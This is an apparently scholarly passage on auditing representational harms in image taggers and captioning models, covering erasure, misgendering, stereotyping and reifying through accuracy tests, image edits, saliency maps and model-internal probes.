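Liu and colleagues wrote the definition for language systems and do not discuss Dollar Street. Applying it to the soap from Nepal is therefore an addition to their work:

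| Part | What one has to specify | Soap from Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what is missing or played down | Everyday life in poorer Nepali homes, here washing |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The tags from the six systems |
| Background conditions | The pattern that should not continue | Image collections that neglect poorer homes, or the prejudice that poor people are dirty |
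| Base knowledge | What the tags should reflect | The contents of the photograph |
| Alternative | Better tags | *Soap* and *washing* |
| De-emphasis | How the tags fall short of these | They omit the soap and put food in its place |

The base knowledge is a weak point. If people in Nepal who saw the photograph without its label also mistook the soap for cheese, it would be unreasonable to expect a tagger to label it *soap*.

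The choice of background conditions matters even more. If the concern is that image collections neglect poorer homes, missing the soap is as bad as missing a spoon. Missing the soap is worse if the concern is the prejudice about dirt, because it removes evidence against that prejudice. An auditor could test for this second harm by comparing the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes for soap, toothbrushes and shampoo with the gap for pens and spoons. A much larger gap for the washing items would support the charge of erasing. Without such a result, the photograph is better evidence of poor service than of erasing.

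Liu and colleagues, who reviewed nine papers on erasure in language systems, criticise a 2023 metric by Schwöbel and colleagues for leaving unclear who or what is being erased. The metric takes the probability a language model assigns to each country as the next word in sentences such as "I am from …" and compares it with the country's share of the world's English speakers. If Pakistan's probability is too low, the model may be erasing Pakistan, or it may be erasing the English speakers who live there, as if they counted for less than those in Canada. Liu and colleagues also ask why the probabilities should match each country's share of English speakers rather than, say, its share of the model's users.

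Dollar Street scores are similarly ambiguous. A low score for Burkina Faso could reflect poor accuracy for the country as a whole, for its poorer households or for a few kinds of object common there. The check on Indian photographs shows that accuracy varies with income within a country, so an auditor who reports the score as the erasure of a nation may have misidentified who is harmed.

### Missing, or described in another group's terms

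Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, distinguish two ways a system can omit a group. It may not represent the group at all, or it may represent the group with the symbols of another, usually dominant one. They call only the second "erasure", because over time it dissolves what is distinctive about the group. For image tagging, both would count as erasing in the sense used here.

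A tagger with a limited vocabulary is likely to omit a group's objects entirely. Nwatu and colleagues searched the class lists of seven well-known image datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their atlas, such as the calabash, a gourd used as a container. The standard ImageNet list of 1,000 classes had eight of them and COCO's had two. Thirty-four appeared in none of the seven lists, though some may be listed under another name. A tagger that takes its vocabulary from such a list can't name the objects missing from the list, even if it can distinguish them visually.

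Accuracy on Dollar Street can detect this kind of absence, but it can also reward a tagger for describing one group in another's terms. If a tagger is given 50 images of charpais labelled *bed*, tags 40 of them *bed* and gives no useful tag for the other ten, it scores 80 per cent. If the label were *charpai*, the same tags would score zero. The clay pot is a more extreme case. Its label is *refrigerator*, so the metric counts that tag as correct even though it hides the local object, and counts the better description, *clay pot*, as wrong.

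Tagging a charpai as *bed* isn't always harmful. A charpai is a bed, and a blind user who has never heard the word *charpai* may learn more from *bed*. The argument that *bed* erases the charpai is stronger if the tagger has separate words for *futon*, *bunk bed* and *four-poster* but none for beds that are common in South Asia. To detect this imbalance, an auditor would have to score the tags against local names as well as Dollar Street's labels. Scoring by function wouldn't help, because *bed* and *charpai* would both count as correct for an object used for sleeping.

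More precise labels would only partly satisfy Engelmann and Susser, who argue that accuracy is the wrong final test. In their view, members of a group may disagree about what represents them, and an accurate description can still help keep the group in a lower position. They would ask whether a description lets its subjects take part in society as equals. A tagger might put both *charpai* and *poverty* on a photograph of a family's bedroom. Both tags could be true, and each would count as a success, but the family might reasonably object to *poverty*.

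## Gender tags tested by accuracy, altered images and model internals

Accuracy is an even less reliable guide for the tags *man* and *woman* than for *poverty*, because a perfect score can indicate a problem. Researchers have tested these tags by measuring accuracy, altering the images and examining the model's internals, so a single output can show what each approach adds.

### Three services and 1,270 parliamentarians

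In the best-known accuracy test, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) ran official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. They chose members from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women hold many of the seats there and skin colour differs widely between the African and Nordic members. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the collection, compared with 4.4 per cent of a face benchmark that the US government had released two years earlier.

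Three annotators, including both researchers, labelled each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist supplied the definitive labels. Types 1 to 3 counted as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker. The annotators judged gender from the person's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the person's appearance in the photograph.

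| Share tagged with the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Comparing only women with men, or only darker-skinned people with lighter-skinned people, would have hidden how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified the gender of 10.7 per cent of all women and 12.9 per cent of all darker-skinned people, and each figure is not much more than half its error rate for darker-skinned women.

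The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were the most consistent and covered the widest range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, 23.8 per cent of whom it tagged as men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported that all three companies released new versions of these services within seven months of the audit. By August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of these women. Publicity probably hastened the improvement, although five companies are too few to prove it.

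If a service can answer only *man* or *woman*, the only error it can make about a woman is to tag her *man*, and that error fits three of the four harms. It may be erasing, because the service fails to recognise her as a member of her group. It may be demeaning, which is how Katzman and colleagues class misgendering. Or it may be stereotyping, if the service has learned to associate women with long hair or make-up.

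Buolamwini and Gebru caution that darker skin may not be the whole cause of the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. An auditor could look into this by sorting the women by hair length. If short-haired women get the tag *man* equally often whatever their skin colour, and long-haired women seldom do, the service is probably relying on a stereotype about women's looks. If the error rate rises with darker skin at every hair length, hair can't be the main explanation.

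### When a perfect score is the warning

Fewer errors are better for all three of those harms. But for reifying, Katzman and colleagues' table lists an apparently perfect score as the warning sign, which they consider impossible to achieve.

For example, an auditor might have photographs of 1,000 people, 15 of whom are non-binary, and a tagger with only the tags *man* and *woman*. The tagger can tag at most 985 people correctly, so its true accuracy cannot exceed 98.5 per cent. If the auditor reports 100 per cent, the answer key must list those 15 people as men or women. The score then measures how often the tagger's guesses from appearance match the annotators'.

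The gender labels that *Gender Shades* used as correct answers also came partly from appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru call the two-category view of gender reductionist and note that it does not address transgender identities. They used it because the services they were testing did.

That view was standard in the field. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) analysed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading outlets for pattern recognition research. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90 per cent of the papers assumed that there are two genders, and more than 70 per cent assumed that a person's gender can't change. Among the papers specifically about gender, more than 80 per cent assumed that gender shows in the body.

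Keyes argues that this model of gender erases transgender people before anyone has run the software. The software can also exclude them in person, since one proposed use was an alarm that sounds when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. Another 12 papers in human–computer interaction used such software as a research tool, and Keyes found no discussion of its assumptions in them.

Whether higher accuracy counts as an improvement therefore depends on the harm. The new versions that the companies released in 2018 misgendered far fewer Black women, which is a clear gain if the concern is demeaning or erasing them. Someone concerned about reifying gender might think the same results make it easier to believe, falsely, that a camera can tell who is a woman.

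But accuracy is a poor measure of reifying even if higher accuracy is counted as worse. A service that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women and one that classifies everyone correctly rest equally on the assumption that gender is visible, so a low score doesn't show that a service avoids reifying gender. High accuracy may make the assumption more persuasive to customers, but none of these studies tested this. An auditor would learn more about reifying by checking whether the vocabulary contains any gender tags, which is an incidence-based metric.

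An auditor learns more from changing which tags count as correct than from changing the direction. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* describes a University of Colorado study of services from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others. The services were more than 95 per cent accurate for cisgender men and women, meaning those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth. They tagged trans men as women 38 per cent of the time and were wrong about every person with no gender identity. The last result was predictable from the list of tags, which had no correct option for these people, but finding the 38 per cent error rate required running the services.

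### After the gender tags are gone

Google stopped applying *man* and *woman* in its Cloud Vision service on 20 February 2020 and now tags everyone as *person*, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). The company told VentureBeat that a person's gender "cannot be inferred by appearance", which is the objection about reifying. However, the company principle it cited was against "unfair bias", a phrase that could cover any of the four harms.

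Google's decision put pressure on other vendors. Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020) reports Sasha Costanza-Chock's view that the change did not go far enough and that every tag on a human being should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable". That demand concerns the wrong done to the person in the photograph, and it would apply equally to correct and mistaken tags.

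Microsoft followed in 2022, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would no longer infer emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair or make-up. These functions were closed to new customers from 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft's reasons included concerns about stereotyping, discrimination and the unfair denial of services. It kept the functions for some accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

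When a service withdraws its gender tags, the mistakes disappear along with the correct tags, as in the example of the deleted *hijab* tag. The service no longer misgenders women, but it no longer recognises them as women either. Accuracy calculated over the gender tags it applies is then undefined, because there are none.

Auditors can still check whether *person* appears equally often for everyone. They can also look for other gendered tags, since VentureBeat noted that systems such as Microsoft's had tags for waitresses and military women. But they can no longer use the public service to test the functions that Microsoft kept for Seeing AI. A person's apparent gender can also still influence the other tags after the words *man* and *woman* are removed, and accuracy alone can't show whether it does.

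### Blue scrubs and pink scrubs

An invariance test changes one feature of a picture that should not affect its tags, then checks whether the tags stay the same. For example, an auditor might take a photograph of a nurse in blue scrubs, with the nurse's face hidden, and change only the colour of the scrubs to pink. The tagger might then change its tag from *man* to *woman*.

One pair could be a fluke, so the auditor repeats the test:

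change rate = pairs in which the gender tag changes / all pairs

Suppose an auditor recolours blue scrubs pink, and the tag changes in 30 of 100 pairs, 27 times from *man* to *woman* and three times the other way. To check whether editing alone changes the tag, the auditor also recolours the same blue scrubs grey, and the tag changes in only four pairs. The colour pink therefore very likely caused most of the changes. Comparing error rates couldn't have shown this, because nurses in pink may differ from nurses in blue in many other ways.

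The conclusion depends on how well the edit isolates the feature being tested. Changing a colour can also change brightness or contrast, as the overlay did in the thermometer test. Matched photographs of different people avoid artificial edits, but they always differ in other details.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* reports a test of this kind on one of its models. The researchers recoloured construction workers' hats and nurses' scrubs without changing the pose or scene. They measured how strongly the model's internal state leaned towards male or female words, rather than the tag it would give. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female association compared with blue ones, and a pink hat cut the construction workers' male association by about half.

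Now suppose the same colour change also switches a tag from *man* to *woman*. All four harms are still possible:

- The tagger repeats the stereotype that pink is for women.
- It reifies gender by treating clothes as a sign of it.
- If the nurse is a man, the new tag misgenders him, which can be demeaning.
- If the nurse is a woman, the tagger recognised her only when she wore pink, and it erases women who wear blue.

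The test shows that colour caused the change, but the last two interpretations depend on who the nurse is, which a recoloured picture can't show.

Passing the test does not rule out representational harm. A tagger that applies *man* to both versions passes, even if it never recognises a woman in scrubs. A tagger that ignores clothing and relies on the shape of the jaw also passes, although relying on the jaw applies the assumption that gender shows in the body. A tagger that ignored every aspect of appearance would have no basis for gender tags, so for reifying, only a service without such tags can pass every version of the test.

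### Which part of the picture produced the word

A saliency map works in the opposite direction, from the word a model produced back to the picture. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used such maps on captioning models, which write a sentence about a picture and often call someone in it a man or a woman. They trained the models on COCO, a dataset for which earlier work had found that models amplify the association between gender and certain objects.

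To make one kind of map, they divided each picture into a grid of 10 by 10 squares, blanked out one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the gendered word fell. In effect:

importance of a square = log P(*man* | whole picture) − log P(*man* | picture with that square blank)

Suppose *man* has a probability of 0.80 for a picture of a snowboarder. Blanking the square with the board lowers it to 0.20, and blanking the square with the face lowers it to 0.72. The board has an importance of about 1.39 and the face about 0.11, so the word depended mainly on the board. This map comes from altering the picture, which shows that methods based on altered images and methods based on model internals overlap. Burns and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which calculates importance from values in the model's late stages without blanking anything.

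They scored a hit when the most important point on the map lay on the person. For the standard model, the blanking method produced hits in 42.8 per cent of pictures, against 21.3 per cent for a point chosen at random. So in more than half of the pictures, the strongest evidence for *man* or *woman* lay off the person. When it fell on an object, umbrellas, benches and suitcases were more common for *woman*, and trucks, couches and pizzas for *man*. Trucks fit a familiar stereotype, but couches hardly do, and their link to *man* may only reflect which pictures are in COCO.

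Burns and colleagues then built a model called Equalizer. During training they painted over the people in some pictures and penalised the model for favouring either gendered word. They also rewarded it for being confident when the person was visible. Both models could avoid the choice by writing *person* or *player*, which makes the results more informative than those of a service with only two answers:

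| Gender in the caption | Women, standard model | Women, Equalizer | Men, standard model | Men, Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46.3% | 57.4% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| Wrong | 34.1% | 13.0% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Not mentioned | 19.6% | 29.6% | 20.7% | 36.4% |

The standard model omitted gender about equally often for women and men, but it labeled a third of the women as men, so misgendering describes the gap better than omission does. Equalizer misgendered women much less often. It also mentioned men's gender less often, which accounts for much of the narrowing of the gap in the top row.

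The maps, unlike the table, can show when a correct caption relies on the wrong part of a picture. In one picture the standard model correctly described a man, but the most important region for the caption was not on him. Burns and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reasons. An accuracy metric counts the caption as a success, although it may rest on the same kind of association that leads a model to describe a woman on a snowboard as a man.

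Equalizer's maps landed on the person more often, with the rate for men rising from 40.4 to 51.1 per cent under the blanking method. That is an improvement if the concern is stereotyping by objects, but not if it is reifying gender, because a model that infers gender from a person's body and clothes still treats gender as visible. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their model can use clothing such as dresses, and that this may be inappropriate for some purposes. They also took the labels they scored the model against from captions by people who had never asked the subjects about their gender and who sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender nobody could see.

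They also painted over the people in the test pictures, so that a model with no other evidence should have written *man* and *woman* equally often. Equalizer wrote *man* about twice as often as *woman*, and the standard model more than 3.45 times as often. The models might have been relying on objects such as trucks and snowboards. But about three in four of the people in the data were men, so the models might equally have been defaulting to the more common word, whatever else was in the picture.

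### A female association behind a male answer

The 2026 study of ambiguous pictures shows that fallback in more detail. The researchers generated more than 800 images of workers in 15 occupations with hidden or missing faces, and a person checked each image and discarded any that revealed the worker's gender. When the four models had to choose a gender, they answered *male* for 88 to 97 per cent of the hairdressers, though women hold 92 per cent of those jobs in the United States. For nurses, the figure ranged from 33 to 58 per cent. No occupation that employs mostly men received mostly *female* answers.

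The researchers wanted to know whether the models' internal states leaned the same way. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer as the model processes it. The researchers converted these numbers into a form comparable with words, and found the 20 nearest words in a list containing equal numbers of male and female terms:

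score of a patch = (female words − male words) / 20

A patch near 14 female and six male words scores 0.4. The researchers scored the whole picture by averaging the 5 per cent of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. An empty kitchen scored close to zero, and adding a woman or a man shifted the score in the expected direction where the person stood. Shuffling the gender labels on the words removed 98 per cent of the signal.

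As a cross-check, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict gender from the model's internal numbers. On 200 pictures of people whose gender was apparent, the probe identified it with 97 per cent accuracy at an early layer. Its estimates for the ambiguous pictures agreed only moderately with the word-based score (a correlation of 0.52). A successful probe shows that the model contains information about gender, but not that the model uses it. In Katzman and colleagues' table, the presence of this information is a sign of reifying when the system is not supposed to apply gender tags.

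The association was male from the first layers to the last for firefighters and construction workers. It leaned female in the middle layers for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, but faded or reversed before the output, and the answers for these jobs were mostly *male*.

To test whether the middle layers mattered, the researchers removed the difference between male and female words from one layer of a Qwen model. The share of nurses it called female fell from 65 to 30 per cent, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60 to 40 per cent. The share of firefighters stayed at zero. They used only 20 pictures per occupation, so these figures are rough. In a second test, adding a female direction switched *male* answers to *female*, while adding a random change of the same size did not. The internal association therefore has some effect on the answer.

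An auditor therefore has two harms to consider in the same picture. The association in the middle of the network between women and a nurse of unidentified gender is a stereotype. Answering *male* for most hairdressers, which happens in the output, is closer to erasing women. Reducing one harm can worsen the other. If a developer had treated any internal trace of gender as stereotyping and removed it as the researchers did, this model would have recognized fewer female nurses as women.

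The female association also faded, though less, in a version of the model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the problem probably began before that training. Where it began doesn't change which harm the answers cause.

### Eight models asked to judge a face

A model may infer many things from a face, including gender. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models with 69 questions on hiring, law and healthcare about each of 1,505 photographs of faces. Some questions supplied the evidence needed to answer them. For example, if a question said that a candidate met every requirement for a job, the right answer was to recommend them. Other questions could not be answered from the photograph, such as whether the person was more likely to be a nurse or a doctor, and the right response was *Cannot tell*.

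They evaluated the responses from four points of view:

- *Soundness* is the share of multiple-choice answers that follow the evidence, or decline to answer when there is none.
- The *parity gap* is the largest difference between groups in how often they receive an unfavourable answer, such as *suspect*.
- The *association rate* is how often a model assigns a role or status when it should have answered *Cannot tell*, and the association gap is the largest difference in that rate between groups.
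- The *bias rate* is the share of free-text answers that another language model judged to be biased.

Three of the eight models show how far these can disagree:

| | Ovis2.5 | GPT-5.2-reasoning | Llama-3.2-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 93.8% | 77.1% | 21.9% |
| Parity gap, in points | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Association rate | 5.4% | 6.9% | 99.0% |
| Association gap, in points | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
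| Bias rate in free text | 12.2% | 1.8% | 14.6% |

Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest association gap of all eight models because it assigned a role or status to nearly everyone. Across the models, average parity gaps ranged from 1.2 to 3.4 points, and average association rates from 27.9 per cent for legal questions to 45.6 per cent for healthcare. Khazaie and colleagues conclude that the models failed more by making unwarranted inferences than by treating people unequally.

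A parity metric misses such inferences when they are equally common in every group, because it measures only the difference in rates between groups. If a model makes an unsupported judgement about 99 per cent of the women and 99 per cent of the men, the gap is zero, as it would be if the model made no such judgements.

Dividing one group's rate by another's, instead of subtracting, can reveal some differences that a small gap hides. InternVL3 gave unfavourable healthcare answers 0.1 per cent of the time for Asian faces and 0.9 per cent for Black faces, a gap of less than one point but a ninefold difference. That ratio is fragile because, with 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions, 0.1 per cent is about one answer, and Khazaie and colleagues report no margins of error. A ratio would also miss a judgement that the model makes about almost everyone, since rates of 99 per cent for both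 groups give a ratio of one.

The association gap measures whether a model assigned any role, not which one. If a model answered *doctor* for every man and *nurse* for every woman, both groups would have an association rate of 100 per cent and the gap would be zero. The parity gap would not detect this either, because the question has no unfavourable answer. Llama-3.2-Vision's association gap of 0.7 points could therefore reflect either equal treatment of women and men or complete stereotyping. To tell which, an auditor would have to compare how often each group received each answer, as Schwemmer and colleagues did with the tags on the congressional portraits.

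If a model guessed at people's jobs and illnesses in the same way for every group, the guesses would still be unsound, and someone could lose a job because of them. But they would not lower one group's standing relative to another's, so most of them would not count as any of the four harms. Gender tags are different because *woman* is the name of a social group. A tagger that assigns everyone a gender from their appearance, with equal accuracy across groups, reifies gender even though its parity gap is zero.

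### From the cause to the harm

How much an auditor can learn from the cause of a tag depends on which harms they are trying to tell apart. For example, an auditor might test why a tagger applied *man* to a woman on a snowboard.

If blanking out the snowboard changes the tag, the tagger probably associates snowboards with men, and stereotyping is the most likely interpretation. If blanking out objects never changes the tag and the tagger applies *man* whenever a face is hidden, it is treating men as the default, which is closer to erasing women. If brightening the picture corrects the tag, the lighting probably caused the error, which may be no more than poor service. It would still be worth checking whether bad lighting affects some groups more than others, because cameras often expose darker skin badly.

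Knowing the cause helps most with stereotyping, since a stereotype links a group to another feature and the tests can look for that link. It helps less with erasing. If a model falls back to *man* on one photograph, that is weak evidence, and the auditor still has to show that women go unrecognised more often than men.

The cause of the mistake matters little to whether the tag is demeaning. The tagger misgenders the snowboarder in all three cases, and whether that belittles her depends on how she and other people take it. Some may mind a mistake that goes against a stereotype as much as one that repeats it. The cause matters even less to whether the tagger reifies gender, because it would have treated her gender as visible even if it had correctly applied *woman*.

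## Image captions measured one harm at a time

Wang and colleagues started with the five harms in the 2021 version of the taxonomy, chose several measurement techniques for each, and tried them on an image captioning system. Many audits instead start with a calculation and leave readers to work out which harm the result indicates. Because Wang and colleagues wanted to develop the techniques rather than audit the system, they describe the assumptions at length and point out where these fail. The paper's main text covers stereotyping and demeaning, and a supplement covers the other three harms.

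### Two datasets and four stages

Like a tagger, a captioning system mentions only some of what is in an image. For example, it might mention a paintbrush only when the person holding it has light skin. Unlike a tagger, it can use any word, and it has to attach adjectives and verbs to particular people. VinVL, the system that Wang and colleagues tested, led the rankings for captioning COCO images at the time. Its vision model turns a picture into numerical features and a list of labels, and its language model uses both to write the caption one word at a time.

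They ran VinVL on 17,360 images from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions. Crowdworkers wrote five captions for each COCO image. Conceptual Captions pairs each image with its alt text from the web, automatically cleaned to remove profanity and replace names with words such as *actor*. Some of these captions barely describe the picture, such as one that is an invitation to try a recipe.

The measurements use information from four stages:

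1. Human labels record what people saw in the picture.
2. System labels come from VinVL's vision model.
3. Human captions come from the datasets.
4. System captions come from VinVL.

A demeaning word can be found by reading a system caption alone, but an omission can be found only by comparing the caption with another stage that is treated as the truth. Comparing stages can also help locate the cause. Suppose VinVL's caption leaves out a woman's paintbrush. If the system labels include it, the vision model recognised it, so the omission happened later. If the human captions also mention it, VinVL didn't copy the omission from them, and the language model is the remaining possible cause.

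Conceptual Captions has no human labels, so its human captions had to serve as the ground truth. If a person and VinVL both mentioned the same object that was not in the image, the comparison would not detect the error.

To compare groups in COCO, Wang and colleagues used labels from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), for which crowdworkers judged the skin colour of people in the pictures on the Fitzpatrick scale and chose between two genders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may have erased or mislabelled some people. Their measurements of other harms therefore depend on assuming that gender is visible in a picture.

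### Words that don't belong in the caption

The first technique for detecting stereotyping is to look for words that VinVL should not have used. These include words for things no picture can show, such as a person's mood or occupation, words more specific than the human labels, such as *apple* where people had put *fruit*, and words for things that could be seen but aren't in the picture. In each case VinVL has added information that the picture doesn't seem to contain, and that information might come from a stereotype.

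By this test, 11,328 of the COCO captions, or 65 per cent, contained at least one wrong word. Things that weren't in the picture made up 68 per cent of the cases, things no picture can show 23 per cent, and overly specific words 9 per cent. For Conceptual Captions the total was 11,539 captions, or 79 per cent.

Wang and colleagues rightly call these figures upper bounds. People don't label everything in an image, so a correct word can be counted as made up. WordNet, which the researchers used to compare words, classes *street* as a kind of *road*, so a caption that says *street* can be counted as too specific. Many of the remaining errors have nothing to do with any social group, and deciding which ones reflect a stereotype requires a person who knows the stereotypes.

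To give that person a shorter list, they scored each word *w* by how strongly it goes with some group *g*:

score(*w*) = max over *g* of [P(*g*, *w*) − P(*g*) × P(*w*)]

The first term is the probability that the group and the word occur together, and the product is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Strictly, *w* is the word's most common meaning in WordNet. They kept words scoring above 0.005 and ranked them by how often VinVL used them wrongly, because a repeated error is more likely to be systematic. Mentioning a *baby* that isn't in the image should rank above mentioning an *apple* that isn't there.

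Because of the subtraction, a rare word can score low even when it is very strongly associated with a group. Suppose, as an invented example, that women appear in 30 per cent of a set of pictures, handbags in 4 per cent, and both in 2.2 per cent. The score for *handbag* is 0.022 − 0.012 = 0.010, so the word stays on the list. Suppose also that Black people appear in 10 per cent of the pictures and guns in 0.2 per cent, always with a Black person. The score for *gun* is only 0.002 − 0.0002 = 0.0018, so the word drops out.

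No word that occurs in fewer than 0.5 per cent of pictures can pass, whichever group it is associated with. Yet Wang and colleagues' example of a stereotyped error is the word *gun* in the caption of a picture of a Black person. Dividing the two terms instead of subtracting them would give 10 for *gun* and about 1.8 for *handbag*, though a few pictures can greatly change the ratio for a rare word.

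### Ties and dresses

The second technique concerns objects that are in the picture and that VinVL may or may not mention. As with the suits in the congressional portraits, a system could stereotype people by mentioning an object more reliably for one group. But captions also tend to leave out things that are small or far from the centre. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for this, in effect:

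log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *c* × group

Here *p* is the probability that the caption mentions the object. The thousand *x* terms give the sizes and locations of the 500 most common types of object, and *group* is the gender or skin tone of the largest person in the picture. If *c* differs from zero, *p* depends on the group even after allowing for size and location.

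Wang and colleagues refitted the model on up to 1,000 random splits of the images and kept the objects for which the 95 per cent interval for *c* excluded zero. That left 23 types of object for gender and 20 for skin tone. Some of these differences may well be due to chance, since testing 500 types at that level would produce about 25 by chance alone. That figure is only a rough guide, because the team tested fewer than 500 types if some failed its data requirements, and intervals from re-splitting the same images don't behave quite like ordinary ones.

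VinVL mentioned ties less reliably when the largest person in the picture was a woman, and dresses less reliably when the largest person was a man. The example pictures suggest different explanations for these two differences. The ties it left out were on women in the foreground, which looks like stereotyping. The dresses it left out were on people in the background, behind a man, where a good caption might well ignore them. Both differences show up as the same kind of coefficient, so someone has to look at the pictures to tell them apart.

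### Demeaning words and missing people

To measure demeaning, Wang and colleagues started with the terms for people that the ImageNet researchers had judged offensive and a list of judgemental adjectives. Many of these words also have innocent meanings, so the team counted them in three ways. The lower bound includes a word only if all its meanings are listed, the estimate includes it if its most common meaning is listed, and the upper bound includes it if any meaning is listed.

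| Captions with a listed word | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, VinVL | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| COCO, people | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| Conceptual Captions, VinVL | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| Conceptual Captions, people | 11 | 37 | 662 |

The paper attributes both rows of human figures to COCO. The last row almost certainly belongs to Conceptual Captions, because the paper concludes in the next sentence that VinVL used fewer demeaning words than people "for both datasets", which requires human figures for each.

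Wang and colleagues attribute the lower counts to VinVL's less varied language. A simpler partial explanation for COCO is that people wrote five captions for each image and VinVL generated one. Where both had one caption per image, the estimates are close, at 37 and 28. The wide bounds are a bigger problem. For VinVL's captions of Conceptual Captions images, the upper bound is almost 90 times the lower, so the result depends mostly on how one handles ambiguous words. One flagged caption describes a clown holding a blank sign. If the image does show a clown, the caption doesn't clearly demean any social group.

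The second technique counts people whom the captions leave out, on the grounds that ignoring someone is a form of dehumanisation. Wang and colleagues used only COCO pictures in which people fill more than a tenth of the image. They subtracted the share of lighter-skinned people left out from the share of darker-skinned people left out:

| Stage | Darker minus lighter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
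| System labels | 0.0022 ± 0.0067 | −0.0045 to 0.0089 |
| Human captions | 0.0003 ± 0.0069 | −0.0066 to 0.0072 |
| VinVL's captions | 0.0113 ± 0.0157 | −0.0044 to 0.0270 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger figure for VinVL's captions may mean the system amplifies the harm, but this is weak evidence because the intervals overlap heavily and the human captioners again had five chances to mention each person. The result doesn't rule out the harm in VinVL's captions, though, since it is compatible with a gap of up to 2.7 percentage points.

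On the Conceptual Captions dataset, the researchers could only check whether VinVL mentioned the same people as the human-written captions. Many apparent omissions were false alarms. In one, the software had taken the word *pop* to mean "father".

A third technique looks for four insults: calling Black men *boys*, calling women *girls*, wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person, and calling Black people animals. At least one occurred in 27 of VinVL's captions for COCO, 45 of its captions for Conceptual Captions and 178 of the human captions for COCO. The most common was calling women *girls*, perhaps because the datasets contain far fewer pictures of Black people than of women. The last technique looks for *female* used as a noun, as in "the female walked in the room". This never occurred in VinVL's captions for COCO but occurred 33 times in the human ones.

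### The same omission under two names

Wang and colleagues named the harm first, so we know they counted missing people to measure demeaning. But like the missing *person* tag, the omission fits erasing at least as well. Katzman and colleagues' first example of erasing is almost the same failure, a tagger that erases Muslims by not applying *person* to people wearing hijabs.

Stating the purpose at least makes it easier for a critic to argue that the count belongs under erasing, and to identify the reasoning about dehumanisation as the step they dispute.

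The weapon raises a different problem because Wang and colleagues classify it under two harms. They list it as a demeaning error but add in a footnote that it is also a stereotyping harm, citing the test in which Google's service tagged a thermometer as a gun. A gun that is mentioned in a caption but isn't in the picture also counts as a wrong word in their stereotyping total. One bad caption can therefore raise both scores. If the two scores rose together across many systems, some of the agreement would come from counting the same captions.

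### Whether more metrics help

Wang and colleagues argue that using several techniques for each harm captures more of its facets and so makes the measurements more valid as a set. They are surely right about coverage, because neither a list of slurs nor a count of people missing from the captions can detect what the other does.

It is less clear that more metrics help to separate one harm from another. Jacobs and Wallach describe a simpler case, measuring someone's height with a ruler:

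measured height = true height + error

If the errors in measuring a person's height average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. But research on dating websites has found that both men and women exaggerate their height, men more than women. Averaging the heights a man lists on ten websites would not remove his exaggeration.

The same reasoning applies to harms, though the formula here is an addition to both papers. Let *D* be how much a system demeans a group and *E* how much it erases the group. Metric *i* is meant to measure *D* but also responds to *E*, with strength *k*ᵢ:

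*x*ᵢ = *D* + *k*ᵢ*E* + error

If *k*ᵢ is 0.5 for all four metrics, it is still 0.5 in their average. Averaging the four reduces the random error but not the confusion between the harms. If only one of them responds to erasing, with a *k*ᵢ of 0.5, the influence of erasing on the average falls to 0.125. Extra metrics help to isolate a harm when the other things they respond to differ from metric to metric.

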